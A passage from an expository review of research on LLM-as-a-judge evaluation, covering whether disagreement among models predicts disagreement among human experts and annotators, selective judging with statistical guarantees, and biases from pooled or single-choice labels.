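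The limit exists in either case, though its exact position is uncertain. Even the best weighted combination of the models' scores left about 80% of the variance in the human ratings on these two qualities unexplained. Some of this variance is ordinary disagreement between people, which no average can predict. Even an accurate average doesn't show how widely people's ratings are spread.

### Items that are hard for models and items that divide experts

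Models may disagree about an item only because it is difficult for them. If some models have learned the norm about battery efficiencies above 100% and others haven't, they will split over a criticism on which the specialists agree. Models can also agree where specialists disagree. This happens when the specialists differ about what matters but the models all apply the same standard, as they seem to have done with significance.

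There is good evidence that disagreement among models marks difficult items. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, six models from six companies sorted what tutors said in mathematics lessons into 30 categories, such as giving a hint or praising a student. The researchers divided the categories into three groups of ten by how much the models disagreed when using them. They then scored the models' combined labels on other lessons against labels that two education experts had agreed on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.66 for the categories with the least disagreement, 0.55 for the middle group and 0.30 for those with the most.

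Changing the model changed the labels more than changing its instructions did. The researchers wrote a persona for each of two experts from that expert's writing, including a doctoral thesis, and had four models label 825 utterances with each persona and with none. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 for the same model with different instructions, and 0.48 to 0.64 for different models with the same persona. GPT-4o's labels under the two personas differed on 110 utterances, while the experts had initially disagreed on 336.

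The models' disagreements were also a practical way to choose examples for experts to label. Experts labelled 120 utterances on which the models disagreed and explained their labels, and another model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, higher than the 57.8% achieved with instructions that the experts had refined over six months. But the study did not test 120 randomly chosen utterances for comparison, so the experts' explanations, rather than the choice of utterances, may account for most of the gain.

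None of this shows that the models disagreed where the experts did, because the researchers scored the models against the labels the experts settled on after discussion. The researchers had also recorded the experts' first labels for the 825 utterances, but the published analysis does not test whether the models disagreed more often on the 336 that the experts disputed.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran such a test. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, and sampled 100 texts per task. Thirteen models labelled the texts, and so did the three researchers, PhD students trained in political science. The models disagreed about three times as often on texts that split the people as on texts where the people were unanimous. The measure of disagreement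 on each text was 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that said yes. In the seven studies where people agreed more, it averaged 0.075 on texts where they were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. An 11-to-2 vote among 13 models gives about 0.26, so even on the texts that split people, the models were usually far from evenly divided.

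We can use these averages to estimate how useful a split would be as a forecast. Suppose a project runs two of the 13 models, chosen at random.

| Chance that the three people split | Studies with more human agreement | Studies with less human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before running any model | 19% | 37% |
| If the two models disagree | 44% | 62% |
| If the two models agree | 16% | 33% |

Disagreement between two models roughly doubles the chance that people are divided. Agreement is much less informative, because it lowers that chance by only three or four percentage points and two models agree on most texts. Agreement among all 13 models would be stronger evidence that people agree, but the published averages don't show how much stronger.

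The overlap arose partly because the models and the people worked from the same unclear instructions. On a task about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, while two older small models did worse. As with missing information in HealthBench, the disagreement came partly from a gap in what everyone had read, and models can detect such a gap without specialist knowledge. Disagreements about the importance of a scientific criticism may depend less on wording, which would explain why models are worse at detecting them.

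The make-up of the panel may also matter. The 13 models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024 to GPT-5.5, so their errors were probably less correlated than those of three frontier models. The people's judgments were also less settled than a trained team's would be, since they had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues call disagreement between models an "informative but imperfect proxy" for ambiguity.

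### Asking one model ten times

Running one model repeatedly is cheaper still. Nakamura and colleagues found that this can also reveal ambiguous texts, but that its usefulness varies between models. The method did badly in a November 2026 study of taste, *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*. Bakshi, Wang and Shahid showed ten people 24 pairs of charts, with both charts in a pair presenting the same data. People chose the chart they preferred or said they had no preference. Five models judged the same pairs ten times each, with some randomness in their answers.

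The researchers used entropy to measure how divided each set of ten votes was. Entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous vote, 0.88 for a seven-to-three vote and 1 for an even split between two options. Votes from four of the five models were much less divided than the people's votes. GPT-4V and GPT-5 Chat were each closer to unanimity on 21 of the 24 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 24. The median difference was about 0.9 bits, roughly the gap between a seven-to-three vote and a unanimous one.

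Even a perfect predictor would not match people's votes exactly, because ten votes are a small sample. If 60% of a population prefers one of two charts, exactly six of ten randomly chosen people will vote for it only 25% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues therefore calculated how well a perfectly calibrated predictor would do if it also cast only ten votes per pair.

Suppose the ten people gave six votes to the first chart, three to the second and one to "no preference". The wider population might divide 60%, 30% and 10%, or 50%, 30% and 20%. The researchers started by assuming that all possible divisions were equally likely, then used the votes to update the probability of each one. They picked one division at random, weighted by these probabilities, and drew ten votes from it. After doing this for every pair of charts, they counted the pairs on which the drawn votes were less divided than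 the people's votes. They repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times.

The calibrated predictor was less divided than the people on 11 of the 24 pairs on average, and usually on between 7 and 15. Counts of 21 and 24 are well outside this range, so the small number of runs can't explain why the models were nearly unanimous. Drawing a new division each time matters because the ten people are only a sample, and treating their exact vote shares as the truth would have made the reference look more certain than it should.

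As in the study of ethical dilemmas, the models gave their own choices rather than forecasting how people would vote. The voters were volunteers who often worked with charts but were not design experts.

A model's answers can also vary between runs when people mostly agree. For a question about video game sales, nine of the ten people preferred a stacked area chart to a heatmap. Both Claude models chose the heatmap every time, while GPT-4V chose it six times out of ten and GPT-5 Chat eight times. A project that relied on GPT-4V's runs would have concluded that people were almost evenly divided.

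The fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, seemed to do best. It was less divided than the people on 15 pairs, which is within the calibrated range, and its votes were the closest to theirs overall. But in 57% of its answers it misidentified the type of chart, such as by calling a box plot a scatter plot, or failed to name one. Bakshi and colleagues attribute its varied votes to instability. A model that often misreads the charts can therefore produce a realistic amount of disagreement without identifying what people disagree about.

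## Letting a judge decide only where it expects people to agree with it

A judge's confidence may be a poor sign of expert agreement, but a project can test this by collecting human labels for a sample of items and checking how often the judge matches them at each level of confidence. The judge then decides only the items at confidence levels where it matches people often enough, and people decide the rest. This approach, called selective judging, can come with a statistical guarantee.

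*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a method for choosing the better of two texts, such as two chatbot answers. The judge estimates how likely people are to agree with its choice. If the estimate is too low, the pair passes to a stronger model, and if no model's estimate is high enough, the pair stays undecided.

### Simulating annotators

To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times. Each time, they show it five past choices by one real annotator and ask which of the two new texts that person would choose. The judge's confidence is the average probability it gives to the preferred text. If the five prompts give the first text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, the judge prefers it with a confidence of 0.74.

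The table compares this method with other ways of getting GPT-4 Turbo's confidence. AUC measures how well confidence separates choices that match the human label from those that don't.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, chatbot answers | AUC, chatbot answers | Calibration error, summaries | AUC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
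| Stated probability | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, example choices replaced at random | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators did best, but prompts with random choices in the examples achieved about 85% of the improvement in calibration on chatbot answers and 75% on summaries. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from knowing people's tastes. Averaging over varied prompts seems to make the judge less overconfident, whatever the examples contain.

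Stated probabilities did badly when Jung and colleagues asked the judge how confident it was in its own choice. They worked better for Ni and colleagues, who asked what share of people would choose a label.

### How the guarantee works

The guarantee has three quantities:

- **α** is the highest acceptable rate of mismatches with the human label, so 1 − α is the target agreement rate.
- **δ** is the permitted probability that the procedure fails to meet the target.
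- **λ** is the confidence threshold. The judge decides an item only if its confidence is at least λ.

Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(judge's label = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The procedure can fail if the human-labelled sample, called the calibration set, happens to contain items on which the judge does unusually well. The method therefore uses an upper bound on the mismatch rate instead of the observed rate. If the judge decides n calibration items and gets k mismatches, the bound is the highest true rate at which the probability of k or fewer mismatches is at least δ.

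In an example with invented numbers, a project has 500 labelled items. It sets α to 0.10 to target 90% agreement, and δ to 0.10 to allow a 10% chance of missing that target. It starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it step by step.

| λ | Items decided | Mismatches | Observed rate | Upper bound | Bound at most 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | yes |
| 0.90 | 180 | 11 | 6.1% | 9.1% | yes |
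| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% | no |

The project stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed, 0.90, at which the judge will decide about 36% of new items. At 0.85 it would decide half of them, but an observed rate of 8.0% on 250 items is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

The project tests several thresholds, but the overall risk stays at most δ because it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It can choose a threshold that is too lenient only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

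The project can then calibrate a stronger model on the 320 undecided items in the same way. With three models, each gets a third of δ. The models' errors may be correlated, as they often are in panels, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee because the project checks every model against human labels.

### Agreement reached and items covered

Jung and colleagues tested a sequence of three models: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used summaries of Reddit posts, conversations from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Auto-J, a benchmark for judges that also allows ties. They set δ to 0.10 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random calibration sets. The table gives averages from the conference submission of *Trust or Escalate*.

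| Dataset | Target agreement | Agreement reached | Items decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| Summaries | 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| Summaries | 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 82.1% | 42.6% |

When GPT-4 Turbo decided every item, it matched people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons and 63.2% of Auto-J. Letting it skip items raised agreement, but higher agreement targets meant skipping many more. At a 90% target, people would have to judge about half the items.

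The guarantee held about as often as promised. On summaries with a 90% agreement target, 90.8% of runs reached the target, and the worst run reached 88.6% agreement. When the researchers set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold using the observed mismatch rate, without the upper bound, 47.5% of runs succeeded. Setting the threshold at 0.90, which treats the model's confidence as accurate, succeeded in 42.0% of runs.

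Later methods offer different guarantees. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among the judgements it accepts. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an undecided item as having no error, so its limit applies to errors as a share of all items, including undecided ones. If such a judge decides 400 of 1,000 items with a 10% limit, as many as 100 of those 400 decisions could be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a second form of evaluation to uncertain items before leaving any undecided, but it defers subjective ratings to future work.

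According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), existing guarantees for judges cover only comparisons between two answers. But the proof by Jung and colleagues needs only a count of matches and mismatches, so the same procedure could apply to labels such as "correct" and "not correct".

### What the guarantee does not promise

The limit on the mismatch rate applies to the average over all the items the judge decides. Suppose the judge decides 3,200 criticisms of physics papers with a 5% mismatch rate and 400 of ecology papers with a 45% rate. The overall rate is 9.4%, which is within a 10% limit, although the judge is nearly useless on ecology. A project that needs reliable judgements in each field has to calibrate the judge separately for each one, which takes far more labelled items.

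The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. More than 90% of runs still met each target, but with a 90% target the judge decided only 31.8% of items, down from 48.1%. They did not test a change of subject matter, which would be a bigger problem for a judge of scientific papers.

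The most important limit for predicting expert disagreement is that the guarantee covers whether the judge matches a human label, not whether experts agree with each other. When an item has several human labels, Jung and colleagues use the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of experts prefer one answer on every item, and the judge always picks that answer. The judge would match the majority of a large panel every time, yet two randomly chosen experts would disagree on 42% of the items.

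Calibrating against one randomly chosen expert per item gives more information about agreement than calibrating against the majority label. If the judge matches that expert on at least 90% of the items it decides, on average at least 90% of experts share its choice. With two possible labels, two randomly chosen experts would then disagree on at most 18% of those items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), no matter how opinion varies between items. A project that wants to know about agreement among experts should therefore calibrate against single experts' labels, even though a majority label is usually a better guide to the right answer.

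A judge that meets its target for agreement with people may still be unable to tell disputed items from undisputed ones. For example, always calling the Nature-family criticisms correct matches a scientist 88.9% of the time, so a judge that did this would probably meet an 85% target. It would then decide every item, including the 129 on which the scientists split. Treating each decision as a forecast that the scientists agree would make the forecast wrong for all 129. GPT-5.4 also wrongly predicted agreement when a fact answered part of a criticism.

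Jung and colleagues checked whether people disagreed more on the items their judges left undecided. They recruited 21 people with at least a bachelor's degree, and three to five of them voted on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, the majority's choice won 90.2% of the votes on items the judges had decided and 81.5% on those they had not. Random voting in panels this small would still have given the majority an average share of about 70% to 75%.

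The judges were therefore more likely to leave disputed items undecided, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The standard deviation within each group was about twice the difference between them. In one published example, Mistral-7B was confident about a pair of summaries on which people had split 60% to 40%. In another, all the models left a pair undecided although 75% of people agreed about it.

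### Judge accuracy where people agree less

Judges agree with people most where people agree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write conversations, such as a customer asking how to fix a printer. Language models wrote alternatives to individual turns, and five annotators compared each alternative with the original. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

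The researchers grouped items by how many annotators gave the most common rating, then measured how often a judge model gave the same answer.

| Annotators giving the most common rating | Yes-or-no judge | Judge using a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% | 63% |

Part of this drop comes from the labels rather than the judge. If 60% of all possible annotators would say yes to an item, a panel of five would vote no by majority about 32% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority answer of all possible annotators would be marked wrong in those cases. At 90% support, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

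The unanimous items may also have been unusually easy. Subasic and colleagues added random replies and close paraphrases of the original turn to the dataset as checks, and people agreed most on these. A judge can easily see that a random reply has different content. A fairer comparison would leave these items out.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Combining several people's ratings into one label can also make a judge look better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this using ratings of software documentation and code. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change.

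On the half of the messages where people's ratings differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant. People's agreement with one another was only 0.40, but comparing GPT-4 with that figure would overstate its lead, because individual ratings are noisier than a median and therefore harder to match.

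How researchers select disputed items can also create a false lead. If they pick items because certain people disagreed, those people's agreement on the items is bound to be low. This doesn't affect a newcomer whose ratings weren't used in the selection. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4 Turbo led people by 0.43 even with the fairer comparison. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to select disputed items. That person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4 Turbo led by less on the same items, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

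Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the pooled ratings less than a person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges. This comparison may favour the older models, because He and colleagues reused the original prompts and the best judge in each original study had been picked using the same ratings.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of pooling by comparing both the models and the second scientist with the same single scientist. For summaries, Jung and colleagues pooled annotators' labels by majority, so 90% agreement with those labels doesn't mean that the judge does as well as a person. To find out, the researchers would have to measure how often one annotator matches the majority of the others on the same items.

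### When more than one rating is defensible

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a rater's choice often doesn't capture that rater's opinion, although even a fair comparison with people assumes it does. The same person may find several ratings reasonable because an item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define a quality such as toxicity. If the rater has to choose one label, the data don't record that the others were also acceptable.

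Suppose half of a panel labels a comment toxic and half labels it not toxic. Each half may think that only its own label is reasonable, or everyone may think both labels are reasonable and pick one at random. Two panel members would give different labels half the time in either case, but they only really disagree in the first. Guerdan and colleagues proved that single-choice labels can't distinguish such cases unless the task has rules for them, such as a "maybe" option for comments that fit both labels.

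When the Nature-family scientists split, some may have held the same view but chosen different labels, especially in the 193 splits between "significant" and "marginally significant". A model that predicted agreement on such a criticism would get the labels wrong even though it was right about the scientists' views.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they find reasonable. If a project can't do this for all items, it can collect both a single choice and all reasonable labels for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. However, they had no data from people who had marked every reasonable label. They assumed a range of values for how often people would accept a second label, based on how the models behaved, so the experiments show only how misleading single-choice labels could be.

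The project could use these fuller answers in selective judging by counting the judge as right whenever it gave a label that people found reasonable. The judge could then decide more items, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Flagging likely disagreement without the model's probabilities

Simulated annotators require a model's internal probabilities. Some providers don't supply these, and they can't be recovered later if nobody saved them. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) proposed a way to find doubtful labels using only the texts and the labels. The task was to rate the difficulty of English sentences on the CEFR, a six-level scale for language learners that runs from A1 (easiest) to C2.

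A small, separate model converts each sentence into an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Ehara takes the two levels that the judge assigned most often and finds the direction from the average point of the easier level to that of the harder one. Sentences should become harder along this direction. If the judge gave a sentence a high level but its point lies among the easy ones, the method flags the label as likely to differ from a human rater's.

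Two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, labelled 10,004 sentences that two experts had also rated. Ehara compared the method with flagging the labels the judge had given the lowest probability.

| Judge and expert | AUC, judge's probabilities | AUC, Ehara's method | Correct among top 20 flags, judge's probabilities | Correct among top 20 flags, Ehara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, expert A | 0.561 | 0.606 | 16 | 20 |
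| GPT-OSS, expert B | 0.558 | 0.547 | 19 | 20 |
| Qwen3, expert A | 0.567 | 0.593 | 11 | 18 |
| Qwen3, expert B | 0.539 | 0.537 | 17 | 17 |

The method had a higher AUC for expert A but a slightly lower one for expert B. It scored higher in all four comparisons on a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The method therefore seems more useful for finding a few labels that are very likely to be disputed than for ranking the whole collection. Ehara tried 11 embedding models and two ways of finding the direction on the same sentences, so the best combination may have benefited from luck. With the same embedding model, the other way of finding the direction did worse than guessing.

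Sentence difficulty also suits the method, because embeddings capture vocabulary and grammar. Ehara warns that embeddings may not capture what makes a science or mathematics problem hard. They also failed to predict which health answers physicians would dispute.

The flags predict disagreement between the judge and one expert, not between two experts. Both experts rated the same sentences, so researchers could check in the existing data whether the flagged sentences are also the ones the experts disagreed on.
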